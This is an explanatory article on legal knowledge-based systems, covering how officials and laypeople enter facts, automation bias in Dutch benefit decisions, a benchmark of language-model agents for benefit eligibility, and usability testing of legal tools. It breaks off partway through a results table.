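# User interaction and automation bias in legal knowledge-based systems

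## Legal knowledge-based systems and the problem of unchecked advice

A legal knowledge-based system (the older name is "legal expert system") is a computer program that applies stored legal rules or cases to the facts a user enters and returns advice. "Advice" here means an answer to a legal question, a recommendation, or the text of a decision ready for signature. Benefit offices use such systems to work out who qualifies for social assistance, company lawyers use them to sort incoming questions, and employees and tenants consult them on public websites to find out their legal position. The advice can be wrong because the stored rules contain a mistake or because somebody entered the wrong facts, and a user who doesn't notice the error may act on it.

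### What the system contains

A typical system has a rule base, a reasoning mechanism, and an interface. *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands* (Groothuis, 2006) describes these parts in MR-ABW, a program that Dutch municipalities used for social assistance. The rule base contains the General Assistance Act, local regulations, case law, and the general rules on how a Dutch authority must reach and justify a decision. The reasoning mechanism is a set of algorithms that applies those rules to the data of a case. The interface displays questions about facts such as date of birth or income. After the official types an answer, an intermediate conclusion appears before the next question. At the end, the official receives an advisory report and a draft decision in a word processor, and can edit them or print them unchanged.

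In the 1980s a group at Imperial College London turned the British Nationality Act into a program. Leith's *The rise and fall of the legal expert system* (2010) reproduces a rule in that style, under which a person is a British citizen if born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act took effect, to a parent who was a British citizen on the date of the birth. A reasoning mechanism can apply a stored rule like this by backward chaining, which means starting from the conclusion ("this child is a citizen") and working back through the conditions. For each condition, it looks up a stored answer or displays a question on the screen. If every condition holds, the conclusion follows. If one fails, this rule yields nothing, and the mechanism tries any other rule that leads to the same conclusion.

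Real systems chain together many such steps. *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice* (Timmer and Rietveld, 2019) describes MagOntslag, a website on Dutch dismissal law that Rietveld helped design. The site contains over 2,000 questions, but each answer determines the next question, so no user has to answer them all.

Groothuis distinguishes programs that support an official's decision from programs that draft decisions without human involvement. In practice, a program of the first kind works like the second if the official signs every draft without reading it.

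### Search tools, risk scores and language models

Lawyers use several other kinds of software that are easily confused with these systems. One is the search tool, which returns documents. Van Noortwijk and De Mulder (2022), in *The Coming of Age of Legal Technology*, give the example of a lawyer who wants to know when company directors are personally liable and already has a key Dutch Supreme Court ruling from 1997. A good search tool will list the later rulings that cite it, but the lawyer still has to read them and reach a conclusion. A knowledge-based system on the same subject would ask about the director's conduct and return an answer.

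A statistical risk score does give an answer of a sort, but by a different method. Van Noortwijk and De Mulder describe a basic method for predicting court rulings. The researcher picks a legal question with a yes-or-no answer, collects rulings on it, and records which factors were present in each case. The researcher then calculates how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome and uses those weights to predict the ruling in a new case. The same kind of calculation produces a score for the chance that a defendant will reoffend. The score is an estimate based on how similar cases have turned out, and the calculation need not include any rule of law.

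A language model composes its answer from patterns learned from very large amounts of text, rather than by applying a written set of legal rules. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that the fluent explanations accompanying such answers make them more believable. In a knowledge-based system, by contrast, a specialist can follow any conclusion back to the rules and answers that produced it, and many systems can print that derivation as a "rule trace". But Timmer and Rietveld caution that a complex rule-based system may be as much of a black box to a lay user as a statistical one.

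Work on legal knowledge-based systems began in the 1970s, and funding followed in the 1980s. Britain's Alvey programme, which strongly favoured expert systems, spent £200 million of public funds on computing research. Developers in that decade built the Latent Damage System, which guided lawyers through six pages of dense legislation, and many prototypes that never left the laboratory. Svensson, of the University of Twente, reports that the Tessec system improved decisions on Dutch social assistance in several studies, but that municipalities declined to adopt it. By 2000 most researchers had switched to the more modest term "decision support system". Leith, an early enthusiast who soon became a critic, calls the whole enterprise a failure and blames developers for studying the machine and neglecting the user. This seems about right for tools for lawyers and magistrates, but much less so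 for public administration. The Dutch Ministry of Planning had a housing-assistance system from the late 1980s and, according to Groothuis, used it to make 1,031,000 decisions on first applications in the year to July 1998. The technology works best when rules leave no room for judgement, as the housing-assistance rules did.

### Two kinds of checking

Advice from such a system can be wrong because of an error in the rules or in the facts, and each needs a separate check. Checking the rules means comparing the system's reasoning with the law to see whether the rule base states the provision correctly and whether the mechanism applied it correctly to the answers it received. Checking the facts means comparing those answers with evidence from the case, such as the payslips, the tenancy agreement and the applicant's own account.

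A rule-based system returns the same result every time it is given the same answers, but it can do little to ensure that those answers are true, so a false answer produces a false result. In *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, De Bruin, Prakken and colleagues (2002) looked for causes of incorrect decisions outside the rule base and the reasoning. They found five in the literature, all in the interaction between the program and its user.

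*Model for knowledge and legal expert systems* (Oskamp, 1993) explains why the user matters so much. Even in an easy case, where the statute settles everything, somebody has to decide whether the facts match the conditions of the rule. Under the nationality rule, the date of birth is on a certificate, but whether a particular adult counts as the child's "parent" may be a legal question, and the program will accept whatever the user enters. Lawyers call terms like "parent", or "shared household" in benefit law, open-textured because applying them takes judgement.

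The rule itself still needs to be checked. Timmer and Rietveld summarise research by Mariette Lokin on how legislation becomes software at the Dutch tax and immigration authorities. Lokin found that the models behind the programs were often not based on a direct analysis of the legislation, and that legislative drafters had little or no contact with system designers. Another Dutch researcher, Marlies van Eck, found that the decision rules inside government systems are often unavailable in a form that outsiders can assess, so even a careful user may be unable to compare them with the statute.

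How much of this checking a person can do depends a good deal on who the person is. Legal professionals, including judges and legally trained court staff, can in principle do both kinds, comparing the rule trace with the provision and checking whether the file supports the answers, but they lack the time. The professionals Timmer and Rietveld interviewed reported that lawyers avoid rule-based systems that don't save them work, and a thorough check reduces that saving.

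Officials are well placed to check facts because they have the file and can usually ask the applicant questions, but they are often less able to check the rule. Administrative staff without a legal background used to make many of the decisions that Dutch agencies have automated, and such staff will not easily spot a misstated provision. Officials may also be unable to check facts that come from another agency's register. Several agencies can treat an error in such a register as true until someone corrects it.

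Laypeople know their own circumstances best, but mostly cannot check the legal rule. Their check on the facts is also weaker than it seems, because they have to understand what a question means in law. The makers of MagOntslag have to put legal terms into ordinary language without changing their legal meaning, which is hard. User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the makers of any such system have succeeded. Westermann (2023) reports that JusticeBot, a public tool for landlord-tenant disputes, was used over 17,000 times and that 86% of survey respondents would recommend it. But a tenant who received a wrong answer may have no way of finding out, and would presumably recommend the tool too.

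### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's advice, or on the absence of advice, without enough regard to other available evidence. Much of the early research concerned pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

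Following wrong advice, as those pilots did, is a commission error. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, such as when a pilot does not correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounded. Groothuis found a legal example of each in the files of a Dutch municipality that used MR-ABW.

The commission error concerned article 43(m) of the General Assistance Act, which allowed the municipality to disregard part of the earnings of parents with a child under five and so pay them a higher benefit. One applicant qualified but did not get the higher benefit. The program contained the provision and handled it correctly, but the official had probably answered one of the questions wrongly. The program therefore concluded that the provision did not apply, and the decision followed that conclusion. Only a check on the facts, not on the rule, could have caught the error.

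The omission errors arose under article 14(2) of the same Act. The program supplied a draft text for imposing a sanction on a claimant but did not help the official weigh the circumstances that the article specifies, and the officials did not consider them. Nothing on the screen was false. This sort of error is hard to see because the official has to remember the missing step unprompted.

Neither error alone proves automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also require that contrary evidence was available to the user. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when no instrument contradicts it makes the same error without bias. They also exclude errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. These conditions are hard to check in old case files, which can show that the evidence was there but seldom whether the official looked at it or had time to. Oddly, the conditions may also mean that a layperson,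 such as a tenant, who accepts a misapplied rule shows no automation bias, because the contrary evidence is a statute the tenant could not have interpreted.

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which they liken to negligence, the user follows the system without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, which they call deference, the user knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. Suppose a program refuses the allowance for young children although the applicant's file contains the birth certificate of a two-year-old. An official who accepts the refusal without opening the file shows the weak form. An official who has read the certificate but assumes that the program must know better shows the strong form. The distinction matters in practice because showing the official the certificate might correct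 the weak form but would not correct the strong one.

Psychologists have offered two explanations that roughly match this division. One is that people use the system's output as a shortcut to avoid the effort of looking for themselves. The other is that they trust the system more than its record warrants. Both have support. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability for the result, so we cannot assume that a figure from a cockpit or an annotation task applies to a benefit office.

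People also reject good advice, especially after they have seen a system make a mistake. An override, meaning a user's decision to depart from the advice, is therefore not good in itself. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

### Current use in Dutch municipalities

These systems are in daily use. Several municipalities and regional services have listed the PKO knowledge systems, a family of programs from the supplier Centric, in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms that its authorities use. According to the register's *Social Domain* entry of August 2025, around 80 municipalities use the programs to decide on social assistance, special assistance and the recovery of money from people who owe maintenance. The programs use a decision tree, in which the official's answers to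 set questions lead to a suggested outcome. A second *Social Domain* entry, from September 2025, says use began in January 2007, and Doesburg's *Social Domain* entry gives August 2019.

Some of the facts in these dialogues come from sources other than the official using the system. In its June 2024 Algorithm Register entry, *Process Knowledge Support*, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân explains that the questions draw on information already stored in its social-services software, some of which comes from national base registers. The register also lists a related system, used by about 50 municipalities, in which applicants answer the questions themselves.

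The entries say little about wrong advice. Both 2025 entries state that the official can always deviate from the system's suggestion, conclude that the risks are therefore small, and report no foreseen risks from the decision trees. This reasoning is incomplete, because the freedom to override protects an applicant only if the official sees a reason to use it, and an official affected by automation bias either doesn't look for such a reason or sets it aside. Groothuis had already warned, based on the municipal files, that users might rely too much on the system and neglect their own knowledge.

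Rijswijk, which has used its system since 2004, is more forthcoming. Its *Process Knowledge Support* entry in the Algorithm Register, from January 2026, lists unwanted dependence on the system and incomplete input among the risks, and training, technical validation and spot checks as remedies. The entry also describes the work in five steps. The official enters the data, the program tests them against the rules, and a proposal appears. The official then checks the proposal and decides whether to accept it, after which the program records the decision and drafts the letter or report. Only the fourth step, the official's check, could catch a wrong answer before the decision is made, and the entry does not include how long officials spend on it or how often they depart from the proposal.

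## How the user describes a case to the system

The user gives the program the facts of a case through a consultation, a series of questions and answers that begins with a goal and ends with advice. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) includes a long extract from one. The group built the nationality program at Imperial College as an experiment and never meant it for use in an office.

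The user wants to find out whether a boy called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program finds a rule with that conclusion, which requires that Peter was alive on that date, had acquired citizenship on or before it, and had not lost it since. The program uses backward chaining to trace these conditions to ones that no rule defines. It then displays questions for the user to answer, such as when Peter was born, whether he was born in the United Kingdom, and who his father is.

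When prompted for the father's name, the user first types "why". The screen then shows how the father's identity bears on the goal and lists the conclusions so far, which are that Peter was born in the United Kingdom and that he was born after the Act took effect. The user enters "William" and then answers seven questions about him. The last two of the thirteen questions are whether Peter, who is eight months old, has ever renounced his citizenship and whether he has ever lost it by official order. The system then displays its advice that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1), and the user can type "how" to see the derivation.

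The questions come in this order because the program processes rules and conditions in the order the programmer wrote them. Sergot and colleagues acknowledge that the order affects the quality of the dialogue and that they put little effort into adjusting it.

The program settles some conditions by calculation, such as comparing two dates, and Sergot and colleagues suggest referring others to an expert. Their example is whether a person had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, which requires knowledge of earlier legislation. In the printed dialogue, however, this condition appears to the user as an ordinary yes-or-no question, and the user types "yes".

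### A worked example: the single person's allowance

Take an invented form of income support, the single person's allowance, and a rule base with two rules.

- **Rule 1.** A claimant is entitled to the allowance if the claimant is at least 21, has a low income, and does not share a household with another adult.
- **Rule 2.** A claimant has a low income if wages and other income together come to less than €1,300 a month.

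The rule base does not define "shares a household". Suppose the courts apply the phrase to people who run a home together, by pooling their money for food and bills or by looking after each other.

Marta is 34 and earns €900 a month in a bakery. She rents a room in a colleague's flat for €450 under a written agreement, and buys and cooks her own food. She does not share a household as the courts interpret the term, so she is entitled to the allowance. An official enters her claim.

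| Condition | Question on the screen | Official's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 21 | What is the claimant's date of birth? | 12 March 1992 | Condition holds |
| Low income | What are the claimant's monthly wages? | €900 | Nothing yet |
| Low income | What other monthly income does the claimant have? | €0 | Condition holds |
| No shared household | Does the claimant share a household with another adult? | Yes | Condition fails |

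The official typed "yes" because Marta had said she lives with a colleague and they share a kitchen. No other rule leads to entitlement, so the program drafted a refusal. Both rules state the law correctly, and the reasoning mechanism applied them correctly. If the official had typed "no" in the last row, the same two rules would have given Marta the allowance.

A supervisor who reads the rule trace will see a valid derivation from four answers. To find the mistake, they would have to read the tenancy agreement and know how the courts interpret the phrase.

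An official can just as easily make the opposite mistake. For example, a claimant's partner may keep a flat across town but eat, sleep and pay bills at the claimant's home. An official who sees two addresses may type "no", and the program will draft an award. This error is probably harder to discover, since the claimant has no reason to appeal.

### Legal judgement in ordinary answers

To answer the question properly, Marta's official had to know what the phrase means in this statute, pick out the relevant facts (the rent and the separate food, not the shared kitchen), and decide whether they fit. This was a legal decision, but the official may well have thought of it as data entry, because the question looked like the one about wages and took one keystroke to answer.

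Even an ordinary word can have a special legal meaning. In the Nationality Act as Sergot and colleagues describe it, a man is the "father" only of his legitimate children, while a woman is the "mother" of all of hers. Parents who marry later can make a child legitimate, so whether a man counts as the father may also depend on the date. The group left illegitimacy out of the printed dialogue to keep it easy to follow. If a program actually lacked these rules, a user who named the biological father of a child born outside marriage would give an answer that is true in everyday English but false under the Act.

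Developers can take some of this work away from the user by breaking a term down into simpler questions. The program could ask whether Marta has a written tenancy agreement, whether the two women buy food together and whether either cares for the other, then apply a further rule to reach the conclusion about the household. In *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues describe a project on British Supplementary Benefit that began in 1986. The legislation ran to some 600 pages, and the clerks who applied it had no formal legal training and relied on an official handbook of about the same length. The group concluded that a usable system would need extra material to put the lowest-level legal concepts into terms its users could be expected to know.

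This approach has limits, because the additional rules would be what Sergot and colleagues call rules of thumb, which developers draw from earlier cases and which may not cover the next one. If a rule says that adults who buy food together share a household, and Marta and her colleague take turns buying the milk, someone still has to decide whether to enter that they buy food together.

Some cases fit none of the available answers. Suppose a claimant's sister moves in for six weeks after an operation, cooks for the claimant and pays for the groceries. An honest answer would be "in some ways, and only for now", but the program accepts only "yes" or "no". It will treat either answer as being as certain as the date of birth, and a colleague who opens the record a year later will see no sign of the official's doubt.

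Whitley, in *Embedding expert systems in semi formal domains*, attributes this kind of mismatch between user and machine to the difficulties of natural language and to tacit knowledge, the things people know but cannot spell out. Whitley's remedy was PESYS, software that used linked documents to show users the system's reasoning so that they could examine the limits of its knowledge.

Officials may still do better with the program than without it. Prakken (2008), in *AI & Law on Legal Argument*, writes that rule-based systems can greatly reduce two major sources of error in benefit offices: officials' incomplete knowledge of the regulations and their inability to handle complicated conditions. The source is tutorial notes by Peter Johnson, who founded a company that sells such systems, so "greatly" may be an overstatement. The basic point is sound, though. Marta's official did not need to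 remember the income limit or the minimum age, but the program offered no comparable help with the household question.

Prakken had earlier worked with Hugo de Bruin and Jörgen Svensson on the errors that remain. They applied their list of five causes of error in the interaction between program and user to a system that a Dutch municipality used to process claims for general income support. This small case study was meant to illustrate how such a list can guide a search for risk factors in a working system. It supports the claim that testing the rule base is not enough, and it gives auditors a way to start looking for other sources of error. It was not designed to establish how often each cause leads to a wrong decision, and a literature study can't establish that either.

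### Fixed forms, adaptive questions and prefilled answers

The simplest way to collect facts is a fixed form, in which every user answers the same questions. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, list the drawbacks of fixed forms and hand-built question trees for people looking for public benefits. Requirements often change every year, and someone has to update the form each time. People who apply for several benefits answer the same questions repeatedly, and some discover only near the end that they never qualified. One advantage of a long form is that it collects facts that can contradict each other. If the form has a line for rent paid to another occupant, Marta's €450 will appear near the "yes" about her household, and a careful reader may question it.

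An adaptive system leaves out questions that can no longer affect the result. In *Legislation in the knowledge base paradigm*, Deryck, Devriendt and colleagues describe one for Belgian notaries, who work out the tax due when a client buys a house. The notary who helped to develop it wanted it to support client interviews without interrupting the conversation. In the first prototype, the notary saw a list of statements about the sale and marked each as true or false, and the program immediately filled in any answers that followed logically from those already given. The notary's office found that this encouraged irrelevant questions. For example, whether the seller holds a licence matters only if the buyer will use the property for social housing, but the statement about the licence stayed on the list after the notary had ruled out that use.

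The revised version works out which statements can still affect the type of registration by tracing the links between rules from each open statement towards it. It treats a statement as irrelevant if every path from it passes through a point that is already settled. Irrelevant statements turn grey, and the notary can hide them. The screen also marks the notary's own choices differently from the program's conclusions, so the notary can see which entries to reconsider.

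Maintaining the rule base was manageable in this case. After a major reform of the tax in 2018, the developers updated it in half a working day, compared with about ten days to build it. But the rule base had only 53 concepts, and a national benefits system would be a much harder test. Deryck and colleagues did not measure whether notaries made fewer mistakes with the new interface.

Adaptive questioning may also make a mistake harder to notice. If the notary wrongly rules out social housing, the statement about the seller's licence turns grey, and the notary is no longer prompted to ask a question that might have led the client to mention buying from a housing company. Leaving the grey statements visible, as the prototype does by default, seems safer.

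Prefilled data save the user from answering at all. The Dutch municipal programs take some of their data from the national population register, according to the Algorithm Register's *Social Domain PKO Knowledge Systems* entry. Prefilling avoids typing errors and spares claimants from repeating themselves. But a register holds facts that somebody collected for another purpose. The population register could correctly show two adults at Marta's address without showing whether they share a household. The official has to make that judgement if the screen displays only "two adults at this address", but can accept a ready-made one with a keypress if it displays "shares a household: yes".

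According to Stichtse Vecht's June 2024 entry in the Algorithm Register, the program also writes the collected answers directly to the case software. A mistaken "yes" could therefore reappear as a prefilled fact when the municipality re-examines the claim. The entry also states that the system generates a legally correct and complete decision, but this requires the answers to be correct and complete.

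Bench-Capon and colleagues sketched a design that reverses the roles. The clerk assesses the claim first, and the program then compares the assessment with the legislation and points out any disagreement for the clerk to resolve. They describe this as looking over the user's shoulder. It would catch a clerk who forgot the income limit, but it would not help Marta. Refusing the allowance is consistent with having recorded a shared household, so the program would have nothing to report.

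### "Unknown" as an answer

Sometimes nobody knows whether a statement about a case is true. Many rule-based programs, including the nationality program, use a shortcut called negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot show that it is true. This is often reasonable for exceptions, because a person who does not appear to fall under an exception probably doesn't.

In other places, negation as failure can reverse the law. Under the Nationality Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Sergot and colleagues explain that if a programmer uses negation as failure throughout this rule and both parents are unknown, the program cannot show that either qualifies. It therefore concludes that neither does, treats that as proof to the contrary, and fails to recognise the child as a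 citizen. To avoid this, they rewrote the condition so that the program asks about the parents' status only after the user has identified both.

The allowance rules have the same weakness. Rule 1 requires that Marta does *not* share a household. If her official leaves the household question blank, the program cannot show that she shares one, so it treats the condition as met and she gets the allowance. If the programmer had written the condition as "lives alone", the program could not have shown that either, and she would have been refused. The outcome depends on a choice of wording that looks like a matter of style and that the official may never see.

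Two other systems handle gaps better. For vague terms such as "good character", Sergot and colleagues' program assumes that the term applies and states the assumption in the answer, as in Peter is a citizen, *if he is of good character*. Marta's result would read "entitled, if she does not share a household", so the person who has to sign would see which question is still open. The notary system instead keeps "unknown" as a third value beside true and false, and draws only conclusions that hold however the gaps are filled. If the notary has not entered the number of children, the program leaves it unknown. In a simplified example with three types of registration, taxed at 1, 7 and 10 per cent, a notary who has ruled out only the third type would still see the 1 and 7 per cent rates as possibilities.

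Both methods can leave the user without a final answer. That outcome is accurate, but an official with a full caseload may be tempted to type "yes" or "no" just to make the system produce a letter.

### Language models that ask the questions

In the newest designs, a language model conducts the conversation and the user replies in ordinary sentences. Toles and colleagues built a test for such agents called BeNYfits, which uses the plain-English requirements of 82 benefits available in New York City. The agent receives the requirements for several benefits and questions a second language model, which plays an applicant based on a written profile of a household. After each reply, the agent has to decide whether it has enough information to predict which benefits the household can get. The researchers compare its predictions with the results of programs they wrote by hand.

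They scored the agents by F1, which combines precision, P (the share of the agent's "eligible" predictions that are right), with recall, R (the share of the benefits due that the agent finds). The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect score is 100. The table gives averages over two sets of households, one chosen to cover as many routes to acceptance or refusal as possible and the other drawn from population statistics.

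| Method | F1 | Questions per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning in words before each step | 35.7 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning in words before each step | 42.2 | 23.7 |
| ProADA, with GPT-4o | 55.6 | 16.5 |

GPT-4o did no better than chance. The unaided models often stopped before they had the facts they needed. They tended to ask only about the applicant when a benefit depended on the whole household, and some asked for a child's age without first finding out whether there was a child.

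ProADA, the researchers' own agent, works much more like a traditional knowledge-based system. Before the conversation starts, GPT-4o translates the requirements for each benefit into a short program. The program first runs with no facts and stops when it needs one. A language model then asks the applicant for that fact and converts the reply into a value the program accepts, and the program runs again. Peter's consultation in the 1980s went much the same way, except that ProADA takes free-text replies and uses machine-written rules.

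ProADA was still far from reliable. On the first set of households, it found only 39% of the benefits that were due, and 63% of its predictions were correct. One of the researchers, taking the agent's role on 39 household-and-benefit pairs from that set, got 90% right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and current models would probably score much higher. One weakness comes from the design, however, because the generated program needs a value for each fact and ProADA cannot continue when an applicant replies "I don't know".

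Free-text replies also leave legal classification to the model. Marta could write that she rents a room from a colleague and cooks for herself, and the model would have to turn this into a "yes" or a "no" for the household condition. A model that can draw on the case law might do this better than a hurried official. But unless the interface displays the model's answer, neither Marta nor the official will know that it classified her reply. Toles and colleagues point out that people can inspect and test the generated program before anyone uses it, but concede that converting replies may still introduce bias. They advise against making an AI system the final decision-maker at any step.

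BeNYfits is not a strong test of this conversion, because the researchers edited the requirements to remove ambiguity and built each profile from the same features the rules use, such as age, income and number of dependants. Of the 61 simulated applicants' replies they checked, 60 were faithful to the profile. Marta has no profile that states whether she shares a household, so she would have to work that out from facts such as her tenancy agreement and her shelf in the fridge.

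## Usability engineering methods and what they found in legal systems

The official who refused Marta's claim found the program easy to use. The questions were short, each answer took a few keystrokes, and the program then produced a letter. A usability test would probably have counted the consultation as a success, unless the testers had worked out beforehand that Marta was entitled to the allowance.

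The international standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular context. Effectiveness is how accurate and complete the result is, efficiency is the time and effort it takes, and satisfaction is how the user feels. A screen that is usable for a notary may therefore be unusable for a tenant. Under this definition, an inaccurate result, such as a mistaken refusal, is a usability failure. But accuracy is hard to measure in legal work because somebody has to know the right answer to every test case, so testers often measure only whether users finished, how long they took and what they thought of the system.

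### What the evaluators do

Some methods work before a program exists, while others need a working system and real users.

| Method | What the evaluator does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Study of users' work | Interviews or watches future users to learn about their tasks, documents and deadlines | A list of requirements |
| Prototyping | Sketches screens on paper, or builds a rough working version, and shows it to users | Objections while changes are still cheap |
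| Heuristic evaluation | Inspects the screens against a list of design principles | A list of defects, usually with severity ratings |
| Cognitive walkthrough | Goes through a task click by click and asks whether a newcomer would manage each step | The steps at which newcomers are likely to go wrong |
| Thinking aloud | Gives users a task and asks them to voice their thoughts as they work | A record of where users hesitate, and why |
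| Field test | Has real users do realistic work with the system | Times, results and complaints under fairly normal conditions |
| Click logging | Has the program record each answer, its time and the final result | Success rates, task times, skipped questions |
| Questionnaire | Asks users to rate the system afterwards | Scores that allow comparison between versions |

Heuristic evaluation is often based on a list of ten principles by the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen. They include keeping users informed about what the system is doing, using words that users know, and giving them a clearly marked way out of a mistake. In a cognitive walkthrough, the evaluator asks at every step whether users will try to take it, notice that they can, connect the button with the result they want, and see afterwards that they have made progress. An evaluator can answer these questions without knowing whether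 the system's advice is right.

Freiberg (2015), in *UI-, User-, & Usability-Oriented Engineering of Participative Knowledge-Based Systems*, reviewed publications on knowledge-based systems in many fields and found that few reported any usability work. Developers tended to finish the rule base before designing the interface. This causes trouble because the two constrain each other. For instance, long questions may not fit a compact form, and some screen designs require questions to be worded in a particular way. Freiberg recommends giving users early versions that already contain real rules, so that developers can correct the rule base and the interface together.

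Freiberg points out two limitations of these methods. Thinking aloud works less well on a polished prototype, because people find it harder to criticise something that looks finished. A click log may show that almost everyone skips a question, but not whether they skip it because the wording is obscure, the question comes at the wrong point or an explanation is missing. Freiberg therefore reads the logs alongside users' written comments.

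### The System Usability Scale

The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a short questionnaire that John Brooke published in 1996. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scoring reverses the even ones. If *x* with a number stands for the answer to that statement, then

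SUS = 2.5 × [(x1 − 1) + (x3 − 1) + (x5 − 1) + (x7 − 1) + (x9 − 1) + (5 − x2) + (5 − x4) + (5 − x6) + (5 − x8) + (5 − x10)]

Each statement adds 0 to 4 points, and the final score runs from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage, and a user who answers 3 to every statement gets 50.

Suppose Marta's official fills in the questionnaire after sending the refusal. The statements below are paraphrases.

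| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 5 | 4 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 1 | 4 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
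| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |

The points add up to 34, and 34 × 2.5 = 85, which is a high score. None of the ten statements covers whether the result was correct, and the official's misplaced confidence even raised the score.

An average can also hide one user's difficulty. *Architecture and usability of OntoKeeper, an ontology evaluation tool* lists the answers of five people who tried a program for checking ontologies, which are structured models of the concepts in a field. All five found its functions well integrated. The average answer to the statement about needing technical help was 2. Four people answered 1 or 2, and the fifth answered 5, which meant they expected to need a technician.

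### A question-answering system for Spanish judges

New judges in Spain take turns on duty, when they have to decide urgent matters, often outside office hours. *After Analysis* (Casanovas, Vallbé and colleagues, 2006) describes Iuriservice, a program that the European research project SEKT built for them. A judge types a question in ordinary words, and the program looks for the closest match among stored questions that experienced judges have answered. It then displays the stored answer and can list related court rulings. Iuriservice is a borderline legal knowledge-based system because it doesn't apply rules to the facts of a case, but it does give its users advice.

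The evaluators for the first two tests were experienced judges who taught at the Spanish Judicial School. They knew what trainees needed, though they were neither usability specialists nor the intended users. For the heuristic evaluation in March 2006, each spent an hour or two inspecting the prototype with a checklist based on Nielsen's principles. They found three problems, all of which the developers fixed: the screen gave no sign of progress while the program searched, the option to look up judgments appeared only after an answer had come back, and the help page explained what the system was for but not how to use it.

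In October, four expert judges attempted five tasks in a cognitive walkthrough and completed all but one. They got stuck when asked to search the stored questions directly, because they did not understand the English abbreviation on a button labelled "See FAQ's". The developers replaced the label with Spanish words for "see all the questions and answers". They also removed a choice between types of search, such as "semantic distance", that had confused the judges.

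Another finding from that session matters more for the quality of advice. When the program asked the judges how satisfied they were with a result, they couldn't tell whether to rate how closely the stored question resembled their own or whether the answer was correct. A developer reading these ratings couldn't have known which of the two a satisfied judge meant. Casanovas and colleagues note that this may be an important issue, but they don't include it among the main changes they list.

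The field test took place at the school over two days in January 2007, with ten trainee judges who came after work. The cases were the sort that turn up on duty. In one, a woman asks the judge to withdraw a restraining order that the judge granted a few days earlier. On the first day, the trainees solved cases with their usual legal databases. On the second, after a short introduction to Iuriservice, they solved other cases with both Iuriservice and the databases. The average time per case fell from 23 minutes to 12, but the gain varied. The time fell from 25 minutes to 18 on one case and from 23 to 8 on another. Nine of the judges and six other legal experts also completed a standard satisfaction questionnaire, and both groups rated the system highly.

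The time saving is large, but everybody used the old tools first, so part of it may come from practice. With so few judges available, Casanovas and colleagues couldn't add a control group, and they say that the exact figures may not generalise. They also recorded the judges' decisions so that independent experts could assess them, but they summarise only times and ratings, not how many of the 12-minute decisions were right. In a separate technical test with 155 questions, the program's search found a good match for 63%, twice the rate for keywords alone. When the search fails, a judge in a hurry could mistake the answer to a slightly different question for an answer to their own.

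The program's matching relied on an ontology of the practical knowledge that judges use at work. In *Ontology Evaluation through Usability Measures* (2009), Casellas, a member of the SEKT team, adapted the SUS questionnaire so that people could rate the ontology itself, because existing methods for building ontologies were vague about how experts should help validate them. Soares repeats this criticism in *Novel UX-Based Approach for Ontology Evaluation* and adds that an ontology can answer every test question its makers set and still misrepresent the field. A questionnaire at least forces developers to ask experts for their opinions and record them. But it measures only opinion, and an expert can find a model clear and easy to follow without noticing that a concept is missing.

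### iTree and German dismissal law

The most thoroughly tested legal interface in this literature is iTree, which the University of Würzburg began developing in 2012 with RenoStar, a German legal services company. It is a "clarification" system, meaning it examines one possible conclusion in detail instead of searching among many. One version deals with whether an employer dismissed a worker lawfully.

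In the system Freiberg and Puppe describe in *iTree*, the main question stands at the top of the screen, with the conditions that decide it underneath, such as whether the dismissal was valid in form. The user can answer a condition directly with "yes", "no" or "uncertain", or open it to see more detailed questions, such as whether the employer gave notice in writing and whether an authorised person signed it. The detailed answers then determine the answer above them. If the conditions are joined by AND, the answer above is "yes" only if all of them are "yes", and a single "no" makes it "no". If they are joined by OR, a single "yes" makes it "yes", and it is "no" only if all of them are "no". If every condition has an answer but an "uncertain" leaves the result open, the answer above is also "uncertain".

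Unlike the nationality program, which asks its questions in a fixed sequence, this design lets the user see the structure and choose where to start. A lawyer who knows the form was valid can say so in one click, while a layperson can work up from the details. In the dismissal version, the tree is up to ten levels deep.

In each test, the researchers gave people written cases and counted how many reached the right conclusion.

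| Date | Participants | What they used | Right conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 21 computer scientists | iTree; the same questions one at a time | 43%; 38% |
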